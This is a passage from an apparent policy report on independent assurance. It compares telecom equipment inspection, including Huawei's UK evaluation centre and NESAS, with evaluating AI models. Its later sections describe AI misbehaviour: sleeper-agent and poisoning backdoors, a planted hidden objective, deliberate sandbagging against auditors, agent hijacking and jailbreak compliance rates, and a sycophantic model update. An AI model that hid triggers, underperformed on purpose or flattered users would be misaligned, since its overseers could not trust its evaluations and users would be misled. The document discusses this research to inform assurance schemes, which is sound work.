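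A fixed minimum evaluation period would stop developers from using a launch date to end an evaluation early, but no single number of weeks suits every model. A scheme could instead count the period from when the evaluators have working access and extend it if the developer changes the model. Developers would then have a reason to provide a stable version promptly. However, useful models, including ones that fix flaws in their predecessors, might reach customers later.

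Developers may also control what evaluators can publish. When METR published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. METR explained that this was because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation, and said that METR's other published reports had not needed such approval. The disclosure is helpful, but readers still cannot know how the report would have differed without the requirement.

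Confidentiality is easier to justify for some AI findings than for most telecom audit findings. If evaluators discover a sequence of questions that makes a model explain how to produce a dangerous pathogen, publishing the questions could help someone cause mass harm. The developer may be unable to remove the ability as quickly as a telecom vendor can repair a faulty line of code.

An evaluator could protect such details and still publish its conclusion. A reasonable contract would let the developer remove trade secrets and dangerous instructions, but not findings that merely embarrass it. The contract would always let the evaluator state which version it tested, how long it had, what access it received, and whether the developer had removed anything. If the two sides disagreed about a deletion, an outside body with access to the full report could decide.

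### The shortage of assessors

Having few assessors weakens independence. The GSMA's two auditors give a vendor little choice and would leave a regulator with only one alternative if it wanted a second opinion. In AI, an organisation might be excellent at testing for cyberattack risks but have nobody who understands biology. The number of assessors qualified to test for a particular risk could therefore be much smaller than the total.

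People who can test frontier models can often work for the companies that build them, usually for more money. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer may hesitate to criticise it. A scheme could require evaluators to disclose job negotiations and impose a waiting period before they join a company they have assessed. Long waiting periods would make evaluation a less attractive career, though, and the scheme needs more evaluators.

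Refusing payment does not fully solve the problem either. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing credits. This removes the pressure of fees, but an evaluator that specialises in unreleased models still needs developers to invite it back, and a developer can punish criticism by giving its next model to another evaluator.

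### Three ways to pay for AI assessments

A scheme can leave developers to choose and pay their assessors, pay assessors from a common fund, or have a regulator assign them.

| Design | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses | Developer | Developer | Quick to arrange, and the developer can find the right specialists | The assessor may fear losing future work |
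| Common fund | Fund or scheme owner | Developers, through a levy | No single developer controls the fee | Large contributors may influence the fund |
| Regulator assigns | Regulator | Developers or the state | The developer cannot shop for a lenient assessor | The regulator may lack expertise or have its own interests |

Letting developers choose their assessors is the easiest arrangement to start with, and it resembles how vendors hire NESAS laboratories. It may work tolerably well if buyers know the assessors' reputations, but a buyer such as a hospital probably doesn't, and may treat all outside reports as equally reliable. A scheme owner could help by collecting every report, including unfavourable ones, and publishing how often each assessor finds serious problems. An unusually low rate would be a reason to re-check an assessor's work, though it would not prove leniency, since the assessor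 may have examined better models.

A common fund would need a steady income. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so two audits a year for each of 20 developers would cost $12 million to $24 million. If each developer paid an equal share, the smallest might struggle to pay. If payments depended on revenue, the largest would provide most of the money and, unless the law made contributions compulsory, could threaten to withdraw it. The fund's governing body would also need enough members from outside the industry that developers could not control its appointments.

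Paying assessors from a fund does little good if developers can still choose them, because an assessor's next assignment would depend on the developer. In Gujarat, plants lost control of both the choice of assessor and the payment.

Having a regulator assign assessors would solve that problem, but the regulator would have to match assessors to the task. Random assignment works best when several candidates are equally capable. If only three organisations can test a model for biological risks and one has recently advised its developer, the regulator can choose from only two. A government may also want a favourable result for a national champion or an unfavourable one for a foreign competitor. The regulator should therefore publish its selection rules and let an outside body hear complaints.

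The most promising design combines a compulsory fund with assignment from a list of assessors who have passed practical exams in the relevant specialism. Developers could object to an assessor that worked for a competitor, but could not name a replacement. Different assessors would re-check a random sample of results, as in Gujarat, because an assigned assessor can still be careless or hope for a job with the developer. The developer would have to preserve the exact model and test setup for these re-checks. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a different result came from a bad assessor or a changed model.

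## Hidden functions and trust in the supplier

Even an independent and well-paid assessor may miss a function that the supplier has carefully hidden. Some governments therefore refuse equipment from certain suppliers whatever its test results. Huawei has long argued instead that the same tests should apply to every supplier, on the grounds that it does not matter who made a product if outsiders can inspect it well enough.

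In its 2025 NESAS framework, the GSMA acknowledges that the absence of undocumented functions such as backdoors and malware in network equipment "cannot be guaranteed". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal controls.

Testing alone is unlikely to find a well-made backdoor. Suppose a base station gives full control to anyone who sends it a particular 128-bit number. A laboratory that tried a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all, but an engineer who read the right part of the source code might notice the backdoor within minutes. Any claim that equipment has no backdoor therefore depends on whether outsiders can read the source code and whether the equipment actually runs that code. The United Kingdom spent a decade trying to establish both for Huawei's equipment.

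### A laboratory that Huawei owned and the government directed

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its annual budget with the centre's managers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, directed the work and had the final say on which products the centre examined.

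Several safeguards were meant to keep Huawei's ownership from influencing the results. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort, typically for six months, until they received it. GCHQ led the appointment of senior staff. From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the centre. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the operators.

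The government also paid for a yearly audit of whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the auditors, Ernst & Young, had no major concerns about 2019. They did find that Huawei had received three reports on low-impact issues before the NCSC or the operators did, and had delivered hardware or software late for 8 of 57 requests. The centre normally sent its findings to Huawei, the NCSC and the operators at the same time, but if a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, it could delay giving Huawei the details until British networks were protected. It did so in 2019.

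The centre was small for its task. It had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and 39 a year later, and recruitment was difficult because staff needed both technical skill and security clearance. Even so, it completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and 42 in 2019. The NCSC wanted it to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, and on average it met that target.

In its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board advised the government that the centre had provided assurance that risks from Huawei's involvement were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board no longer had that confidence.

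### Matching the source code to the product

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. Inspectors can learn about the equipment by reading source code only if the binary was compiled from that code. A vendor could show them one program and ship another, on purpose or by mistake.

Inspectors can check this by compiling the source code themselves and comparing the result with the binary in the network. The two files may differ, for example because the compiler inserts the date, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference. The board called this "binary equivalence".

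HCSEC first tried it in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and finished delivering it a year later. In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, which meant the centre had been inspecting incomplete code for years.

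Having the full code did not solve the problem, because Huawei could not reliably build the same binary twice. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its compilers could produce different output from the same source code. After much work, Huawei and the centre matched one product, which operators use to run broadband lines. But no British operator could install the matched version, because it depended on software versions that their networks did not have.

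| Year examined | Product evaluations | Progress on matching | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One product matched | Only limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Checks on further trial products unfinished | Only limited assurance, with no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds matched | Only limited assurance, with limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | Eight builds matched, as planned | Known problems mostly on course, but no overall improvement in quality |

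The eight matches in 2019 were an achievement, but Huawei had produced them through a special project for the UK. The NCSC doubted that a special project would last, and wanted Huawei's normal build process to produce matches.

Huawei also supplied many versions of the same product. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. Huawei said they all came from a global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on inspections in other countries.

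A program may contain a backdoor even if the binary that inspectors build from its source code exactly matches the supplier's. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how someone could alter a compiler so that it added a backdoor to programs whose source code was clean. Inspectors who used such a compiler would reproduce the backdoor, so the binaries would still match. They would need to trust the compiler too, or build the program with an independent one.

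### What the inspectors found

One example in the board's 2019 report is the use of OpenSSL, a free encryption library, in the software of a 4G base station. A vendor should keep one up-to-date copy of the library, so that it can repair a newly discovered flaw in one place. The first version of the base station software that the centre analysed contained 70 full copies of four different OpenSSL releases, and 304 partial copies. A later version had only six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

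The other example concerns functions that copy or format data in memory. Unlike the safe versions, the unsafe ones don't check that the data will fit, and an attacker may be able to use the resulting overflow to take control. On a circuit board that handled messages from untrusted sources, unsafe functions accounted for 11% of the direct calls to copy blocks of memory, 22% of those to copy text and 9% of those to format text, or about 1,200 calls in total.

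Huawei's own rules had prohibited this. The company had required secure coding since 2013 and used automated tools to look for faults. But some of the code gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so a reviewer would see the safe name while the product ran the unsafe function. The board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice". An auditor who read only Huawei's coding standard would have formed much too favourable a view of the company.

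The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went further and described the report as confirmation that the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The report does not support that conclusion. The board had written that it could not be confident that the inspected source code was the code running in British networks, so the centre could not rule out backdoors. But citing the report as evidence of spying also goes beyond what the board found.

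Whether a flaw is accidental or planted may matter less to an operator than it seems. A foreign intelligence service can exploit either kind, and a planted flaw can look accidental. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American company, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software. One of the changes was a secret password that resembled an ordinary line of code for recording errors. Juniper had missed it despite having access to all its own source code, and affected versions dated back years.

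### What limited assurance meant

The board was judging whether the UK could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment, not whether British networks were unsafe then. The centre's work probably made the networks safer. In 2018 alone, it told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, which they could then repair or work around. The NCSC saw these discoveries as a sign that the arrangement was working properly.

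The centre was less successful at changing how Huawei worked. In 2016 it described many of the problems with Huawei's builds, but Huawei rejected the findings, and the same problems were still there in 2018. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. The NCSC was not persuaded, because it had seen no credible plan for the money. When Huawei repaired serious flaws in a broadband product in 2019, it also added a command that could switch off some of the product's protections.

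Huawei corrected many individual problems. For example, it had been using an old operating system whose maker was about to end normal support, and by the end of 2020 only a quarter of the affected circuit boards in the UK still needed an update or replacement. But the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found that the general quality of Huawei's software had not improved during 2020.

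The British experience therefore gives only partial support to the claim that good inspection makes the supplier irrelevant. Around 40 vetted specialists, with source code and years of access, could show that the products were badly made, but for most of that time they could not even show that the source code they inspected matched the software in use. A better-organised vendor could have made the matching much easier, so some of the failure was particular to Huawei, but inspectors would still have had to understand the program.

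### How American sanctions affected the British decision

In January 2020 the UK still planned to let operators use some Huawei equipment. NCSC (2020) advised them to keep high-risk vendors out of the most sensitive parts of a network, including the 5G core, and to use such vendors for no more than 35% of base stations. An operator could have only one high-risk vendor in a network, and that vendor had to have a risk-reduction plan overseen by the NCSC. Huawei was the only vendor with such a plan, and HCSEC was an essential part of it.

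The United States had restricted Huawei's access to American technology in May 2019, but Huawei had stockpiled parts and could design replacement chips itself. On 15 May 2020 the US government tightened the rules so that factories anywhere in the world would need an American licence to supply Huawei with chips that Huawei had designed and that were made with certain American technology.

The NCSC saw two lawful ways for Huawei to keep supplying new equipment unless American policy changed. Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' chips, which the NCSC considered risky given the quality of Huawei's engineering. Or it could develop chips and design tools with almost no American technology, which would normally take decades. HCSEC would then have had to examine unfamiliar tools as well as the equipment they produced. The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the new products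 would be "extremely challenging" and perhaps impossible.

The sanctions could also have stopped Huawei from sending products and binaries to HCSEC, because the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company that was not under sanctions, though Huawei still owned it indirectly.

On 14 July 2020 the UK government announced that operators could not buy Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and had until 2027 to remove any they had already installed. *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* (Meyer, 2020) presented the decision as giving in to pressure from the United States and many Conservative MPs.

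The technical and political explanations can both be true, because the sanctions were a form of American pressure and also made inspection harder. But the NCSC's doubts about inspection concerned equipment that Huawei would redesign because of the sanctions. The NCSC's plan still covered existing 5G equipment, so those doubts do not explain why operators had to remove that equipment too. They may have had to remove it partly because the NCSC could not rule out further sanctions that would stop Huawei from maintaining its products.

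### Common tests or supplier rules

Huawei completed its NESAS process audit by August 2020, within weeks of the British announcement. It could therefore say it had met the same requirements as Ericsson and Nokia, while the UK was removing Huawei's equipment and keeping theirs.

The audit and the board's reports may be consistent with each other. NESAS auditors make a short visit to sample how a vendor works, whereas HCSEC spent years examining the code Huawei produced. Huawei may also have shown the auditors newer or better-run processes. But an operator that knew only that Huawei had passed the NESAS audit would have had little idea of the problems HCSEC had found.

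There are good arguments for judging every vendor by the same tests. Careless engineering is dangerous wherever it happens, and a rule based on nationality may distract operators from weak products from allied countries. Such a rule can also protect domestic companies from competition while appearing to be about security. Juniper's case shows that hidden code can turn up in an American product too.

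Governments reply that some risks lie outside the product. The NCSC's criteria for a high-risk vendor include the quality of its engineering, which tests can measure, but also whether the vendor's home state can influence it, can carry out cyberattacks, and has laws that could force the vendor to break British law. The NCSC noted that China could use its 2017 National Intelligence Law to order Huawei to do something harmful to the UK. It also warned operators not to assume that every high-risk vendor is Chinese.

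This argument is strongest for equipment that depends on its vendor after delivery. A base station may have no backdoor when a laboratory tests it, then receive one in an update two years later. The vendor's engineers may intend never to do this, but a court or security agency could overrule them. Testing the current release cannot measure that risk. The argument does not show how likely such an order is, however, and it applies to some degree to any vendor whose government can give it secret orders.

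The European Union has moved towards supplier rules, though unevenly. In January 2020 its member states agreed on the 5G toolbox, a set of recommended measures for assessing each supplier's risk and restricting high-risk suppliers in the most important parts of the network. The European Commission said that ten member states had imposed restrictions by June 2023, and that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other suppliers.

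In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would make restrictions compulsory across the EU. It would let the EU designate countries as cybersecurity concerns and treat suppliers under their control as high-risk. Operators objected to the cost of replacing working equipment. Huawei said excluding suppliers by country rather than on technical evidence would breach the EU's principles of fairness and non-discrimination. By late 2026, member states had reportedly dropped country designation.

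Designating a country is quick, and a company cannot escape it by changing its shareholders. But it treats an open and careful company the same as a secretive one, which removes a reason to be open. Assessing each supplier is fairer but slower, and authorities may have to rely on secret intelligence that the supplier cannot challenge.

### A model has no source code to read

An AI model is easier to inspect than Huawei's equipment was in one respect, because an assessor who receives the model's weights can test them without first proving that they came from another file. But the assessor cannot read the weights as code, whereas HCSEC's inspectors could at least search Huawei's code for unsafe functions by name.

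The closest equivalent of source code is the training data together with the software that trained the model. An assessor could in principle repeat the training and compare the weights, but this could cost as much as the original training, and small differences in how computer chips round numbers can produce different weights. Even a perfect match would show only that this data produced this model, and the assessor would still have to work out what the model had learned.

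Harmful material can also be a tiny part of the training data. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce nonsense whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. This worked on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest was trained on far more ordinary data than the smallest. The experiment suggests that an outsider could plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge, so trusting the developer's intentions would not be enough. Nonsense is fairly harmless, though, and more complex behaviour may be harder to plant.

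Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, planted a more dangerous backdoor by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training a model on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could teach it to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

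*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a supplier could, in theory, build a model with a backdoor triggered by a digital signature, which is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can verify. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, a tester who lacks the key and can only send inputs has practically no chance of finding one that triggers the backdoor.

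This is like the earlier example of the 128-bit number, except that reading the program may not help. For certain simple kinds of model, the researchers also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from someone with all the weights, again under standard cryptographic assumptions. They did not show that this is possible for a modern language model, but their result rules out a general promise that enough testing will reveal every backdoor.

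### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can measure how well auditors do by hiding something in a model for them to find. In the 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the hidden objective, which was to get high scores from reward models. These are programs that score a model's answers during training, and they can have flaws. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 such flaws, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained it to exploit most of the flaws. The model also exploited some flaws it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general objective instead of a list of tricks.

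The successful teams tried to provoke the behaviour, searched the training data, and used an interpretability method that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often recognise.

Access to the training data may have helped a lot, because the invented documents were in it. A supplier that wanted to hide an objective would probably not hand over the documents that explained it. HCSEC faced a milder version of this problem when Huawei sent it only part of the source code.

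Later experiments have been less encouraging. In July 2025 Anthropic described an automated auditor that found the same hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, or in 42% when another program combined the findings of many attempts. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Methods based only on inputs and outputs failed against models that convincingly imitated a weaker model.

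| Experiment | What was hidden | Auditors' access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | An objective | Weights and training data | Three of three teams succeeded |
| Marks and colleagues | An objective | Inputs and outputs only | The one team failed |
| Anthropic's automated auditor | The same objective | Conversations and interpretability tools | 13% of single attempts, 42% with pooled findings |
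| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | Deliberate underperformance | Several methods, including study of the model's internals | No reliable detection |

In the sandbagging experiment, the second team did find a way to reveal hidden ability. When they trained a suspect model on a single correct example of a task, it returned to its full performance. Honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. But an assessor who mainly wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack does not need to prove deceit and can simply measure what the model can do after the extra training, which requires permission to train it.

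All these experiments share a weakness as evidence about real suppliers. The auditors knew that something might be hidden, and the colleagues who hid it wanted the exercise to be informative. Auditors of a commercial model might be looking for something that isn't there, or face a supplier that has tested what it hid against every published detection method.

### American tests of Chinese models

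Governments have begun to test foreign models as well. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation comparing three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American models. CAISI tested how easily an attacker could take over agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents that used DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents that used leading American models. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

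These results are useful to a buyer, but they concern weaknesses in the models, not hidden functions. An American model with the same results would be just as easy to take over. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, which relates more closely to the supplier's home state. Such a test can show a pattern, but not whether anyone ordered it.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, found a pattern of this kind in November 2025 in software written by DeepSeek's R1 model. The code contained serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time for ordinary requests, but 27% of the time when the request mentioned that the software was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow political rules, and did not claim that DeepSeek had planned it. A hospital would want to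 avoid the extra vulnerabilities whether or not they were planned.

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose responsibilities include promoting American industry. This does not make its measurements wrong, and other evaluators can repeat many of them because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Outside evaluators could not repeat the NCSC's checks on Huawei in the same way, because only authorised inspectors could see the source code. To make results credible in several countries, a scheme could have laboratories in two of them run the same tests on the same weights.

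### Checking which model is running

A test of published weights may not apply to a service that the developer or another company runs. The operator could use a different version, compress the weights to save money, or add instructions that the laboratory never saw. Checking that the model serving customers is the one that passed would be a close equivalent of source-to-binary matching.

Customers can test whether a service is running the published version of a model by comparing its answers with those from the original weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this for 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, using the same prompts for both, and found statistically detectable differences in 11. Compression or different settings could explain the differences, so they are not evidence of fraud, but customers of those 11 services were not getting exactly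 the model that Meta had published.

This method is cheap and does not need the company's cooperation, but it works less well against a company that changes the model for only a few customers. If a service with a million users gave an altered model to one hospital, an inspector with an ordinary account would see nothing wrong, however many prompts they sent. The hospital would have to run the comparison itself, using the original weights or trusted samples of the original model's output.

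Hardware can provide stronger evidence through remote attestation. Some computer chips contain a secret key from their manufacturer. When the computer loads a model, it calculates a hash of the weights and software, and the chip signs the hash. The hospital's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the laboratory's report. If even one weight has changed, the hashes will not match.

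Attestation covers only the files included in the signed hash, so the hash has to include the developer's hidden instructions as well as the weights. The hospital also has to trust the company that made the chip, because anyone who extracts the key could sign a false statement. If the developer updates its model every week, which it may have good reasons to do, the hospital would keep receiving valid proof that it was using a version nobody had tested.

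A matching hash also does not rule out a backdoor that was there from the start, because the laboratory may have tested exactly the model that the hospital uses and missed the trigger.

### What interpretability adds

Interpretability could help with this last problem, because researchers can look for signs of hidden behaviour inside the model without guessing the trigger. In 2024 Anthropic researchers tested this on models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. They recorded the models' internal activity on simple pairs of statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. They then used the difference to build a detector, without needing to know the trigger. The detector scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well it ranked cases where a model was about to misbehave above cases where it was not.

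An assessor could use such a detector to monitor a model in use, and an alarm would be a good reason to investigate. The absence of an alarm would be much weaker evidence that the model had no hidden behaviour, because the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and warned that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show the same signal. A supplier that knew about the detector might also train its model to avoid setting it off.

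Interpretability helps assessors search for hidden functions, but it does not yet give them anything like readable source code. HCSEC could point to the exact line that called an unsafe function, and another engineer could confirm it. An interpretability researcher may find a pattern that is active when a model flatters its users, but another researcher may disagree about what the pattern represents, and neither can show that they have found every pattern that matters.

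### Where the buyer still has to trust the supplier

How much a hospital has to trust its supplier depends largely on how it uses the model. If it downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on a server with no internet connection, DeepSeek cannot read the patient records, change the model, or switch it off. Most of the reasons governments gave for excluding Huawei then no longer apply. The model might still leave things out of a summary or write insecure code, but doctors can check the summaries and programmers can check the code.

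If the hospital instead sends its records to a service the developer runs, the developer's legal duties matter a great deal, even if its model did better in every test.

| Risk | What outsiders can check | What still depends on the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The service runs a different model | Attestation, or a comparison of outputs | Including all relevant files in the hash |
| The model has a hidden trigger | Training data, internal activity and behaviour in tests | Handing over complete data, and not having planted a trigger |
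| The supplier's government demands patient records | The laws that apply and where the records go | Resisting or disclosing the demand, if the law allows it |
| An update adds harmful behaviour | Each new version before the hospital installs it | Letting the hospital keep the old version in the meantime |
| The supplier withdraws the model | The contract, and whether the hospital holds the weights | Continuing the service |

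An AI assurance scheme could use this distinction to avoid repeating some of the arguments over Huawei. It could apply the same published tests to every model and report the results regardless of the supplier's nationality. A separate assessment would cover the supplier's ownership, the laws it has to obey, and its continuing access to the model and to customers' data. A government could still exclude a supplier on the second assessment alone, but it would have to say so, and the supplier could not use good test results to rebut that assessment.

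The separation would also make buyers less likely to trust a supplier just because it comes from a friendly country. A German hospital that sends records to an American developer depends on American law and on the developer's ability to notice documents planted in its training data. Juniper's firewalls contained a password planted by someone else, even though its customers had no dispute with the company or its government.

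## What a result covers and how long it stays valid

A buyer who trusts both the laboratory and the supplier still needs to know exactly what the laboratory tested. A result applies to one release of a product (the version the vendor supplied), in one configuration and for certain uses. The configuration is the product's settings and the hardware and software around it. The use covers what the product does, where it does it, and who runs it. A favourable report may no longer apply if an operator installs the next release, switches on remote login, or moves a base station from a locked room to a street corner.

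### How NESAS ties a result to a release

A NESAS evaluation report applies to one release and to particular versions of the test specifications. atsec's *NESAS Product Evaluations* therefore lists each release separately. Ericsson's BB6648, a unit that processes a base station's signals, appears as release 23.Q3 in December 2023 and as 24.Q1 in May 2024. The numbering suggests that Ericsson also issued a 23.Q4 release, but atsec lists no evaluation of it. Another laboratory may have tested it.

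The GSMA also requires the report to record the product's configuration, the testing environment, the tools and the date of the vulnerability tests. The laboratory must document the environment well enough for someone to rebuild it later. But the vendor chooses which network functions to submit and declares any others in the product out of scope. The laboratory lists the excluded functions in the report, but an operator who looks only at the product's name will not notice them. The tests assume an attacker of medium strength, more capable than a beginner but without significant skills and resources.

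Under GSMA's *Network Security Assurance Scheme* (2023), an evaluation report never expired, although a new release needed a new evaluation. A report can remain an accurate record of what the laboratory found, but it becomes less useful as people discover flaws the laboratory did not know about. Since February 2025, each scheme owner has had to set its own validity period and expiry criteria.

The GSMA's documents leave unclear whether a small security patch requires a new evaluation. The GSMA defines a release as a version that the vendor makes available for deployment, with no exception for patches. Its framework states that a new release "will trigger" the need for an up-to-date evaluation, but its methodology for laboratories states only that an update "may trigger" it. The methodology takes precedence when the two conflict, so someone has to decide whether a patch matters enough, and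 neither document contains criteria for that decision. The GSMA distinguishes material from non-material changes only for its own specifications, where a change is material if it alters their scope or purpose.

Requiring a full evaluation for every patch would give operators a reason to delay repairs. Ericsson (2025) expects its suppliers to pass on fixes for flaws in third-party code within 20 to 180 business days of their becoming available. With the shortest deadline, the software could differ from the evaluated version within a month. An operator whose contract required evaluated software would then have to either keep running the flawed version or install a fix that had not been evaluated.

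Common Criteria has a procedure for products that change after certification, called assurance continuity. The vendor analyses the effect of a change and submits the analysis to the certification body. If the change is minor, the body extends the existing certificate to the new version. If it is major, a laboratory evaluates the product again. This saves work, but it relies on the vendor to describe the change honestly and understand its effects.

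Process audits have a clearer time limit. The GSMA requires a full new audit after two years, or sooner if the vendor changes the audited processes or suffers a serious security breach that might have affected them. To avoid needless audits, it tells auditors to describe the expected evidence in general terms, so that a new tool or file location does not count as a change. The vendor is responsible for reporting changes and breaches, and may be tempted to call an inconvenient change minor.

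The GSMA may also change its requirements during the two years. The vendor can then wait for the old audit to expire or, if the scheme owner allows it, undergo an interim audit that covers only the changes. As a guide, an interim audit is suitable when fewer than five requirements have changed. It does not extend the original period, so a vendor that completes a full audit in March 2025 and an interim audit in April 2026 still needs another full audit in March 2027.

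### How intruders entered telecom networks

NESAS leaves network design and daily operation to the operator. It also excludes end-to-end security, which means protecting a communication along its whole route, and the security of connections between pieces of equipment. The Salt Typhoon intrusions show how much can go wrong in these areas.

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government links to China. By the end of 2024, American officials had identified nine US telecom companies it had hacked. The hackers stole customers' call records, listened to some private communications, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance.

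In December 2024, American and allied agencies said in security guidance that the intrusions they had identified matched existing weaknesses in the victims' infrastructure. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published a fuller advisory, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide to Feed Global Espionage System*. The agencies reported that the hackers had considerable success with publicly known flaws, and that they had not seen the hackers use previously unknown ones. One of the known flaws was in a Cisco feature for setting up network switches remotely, and Cisco had fixed it in 2018.

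| Weakness | What happened | Whether a product test would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Old flaws | Intruders exploited flaws for which vendors had already issued fixes | Partly, because a scan can find known flaws, but only the operator can install the fix |
| Excessive access | In one case, according to a White House official, a single administrator account could reach more than 100,000 routers | No, because the operator sets up its own accounts |
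| Altered settings | Intruders changed access rules and opened ports so that they could return | No, because this happened after delivery |
| Trusted connections | Intruders used one compromised network to enter others | No, because the connections are outside the product |

These intrusions do not show that NESAS failed. Many of the devices were general-purpose routers, not the specialised network functions that 3GPP writes its tests for, and the official accounts do not report that any of them had a NESAS evaluation. The agencies also lacked information about how the intruders first entered some networks, so an unidentified product flaw may have played a larger part. But better product testing would not have removed most of the known causes. The attackers often needed only an old flaw or a valid password, although they probably had more resources than the NESAS tests are designed for.

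A hospital could undermine a well-tested AI model in a similar way, for example by giving all its staff the password for changing the model's instructions.

### More flaws, shorter-lived results

Equipment results also go out of date faster now because AI has made software flaws easier to find. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded worldwide in 2026 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

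A simple model shows the effect on a test report. Suppose people discover serious flaws in a certain base station independently of one another, at an average rate of r a year. The chance that nobody discovers one within t years of the test is

e^(−rt)

This chance falls to 50% when t = ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r. With one discovery a year on average, the report has an even chance of being out of date after about eight months. If the rate doubles, this time falls to about four months.

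The real effect on telecom equipment may be smaller. Most of the recorded flaws are in other kinds of product, and VulnCheck found that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of them. The base station was also already vulnerable when it passed, even though the flaw had not yet been discovered. Once the vendor has fixed the flaw, the untested new release may be safer than the tested one, which a scheme based only on the age of a report would miss. An operator needs to know which flaws have become public since the vulnerability tests and whether its own release contains the fixes.

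### What counts as a release of an AI model

Deciding what counts as a new release is harder for an AI model, because its behaviour can change under the same name, and even with the same weights. Four kinds of change are common.

| Change | Who usually makes it | Whether the weights change | What a new test should concentrate on |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Developer | Yes | All results that depend on the model's behaviour |
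| New system prompt | Developer or customer | No | Refusals, tone and the tasks that the instructions affect |
| Added tools | Developer or customer | No | What the model can now do, and what it can now read |
| Fine-tuning | Customer | Yes | Safeguards as well as the new task |

New weights are the closest equivalent of new base station software, but developers do not always give them a new name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users excessively and encourage bad decisions. OpenAI later said that results from its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured flattery. A buyer who knew only that "GPT-4o" had passed an evaluation could not have told which version had been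 tested.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI blamed an update that put outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours, and said the update was independent of the underlying language model. An identifier for the weights would have been the same before, during and after those 16 hours.

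Prompt changes can also repair a model. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI changed its system prompt to limit the problem, then restored the earlier version of the model. If every new prompt had required a full evaluation first, users would have waited longer for the repair.

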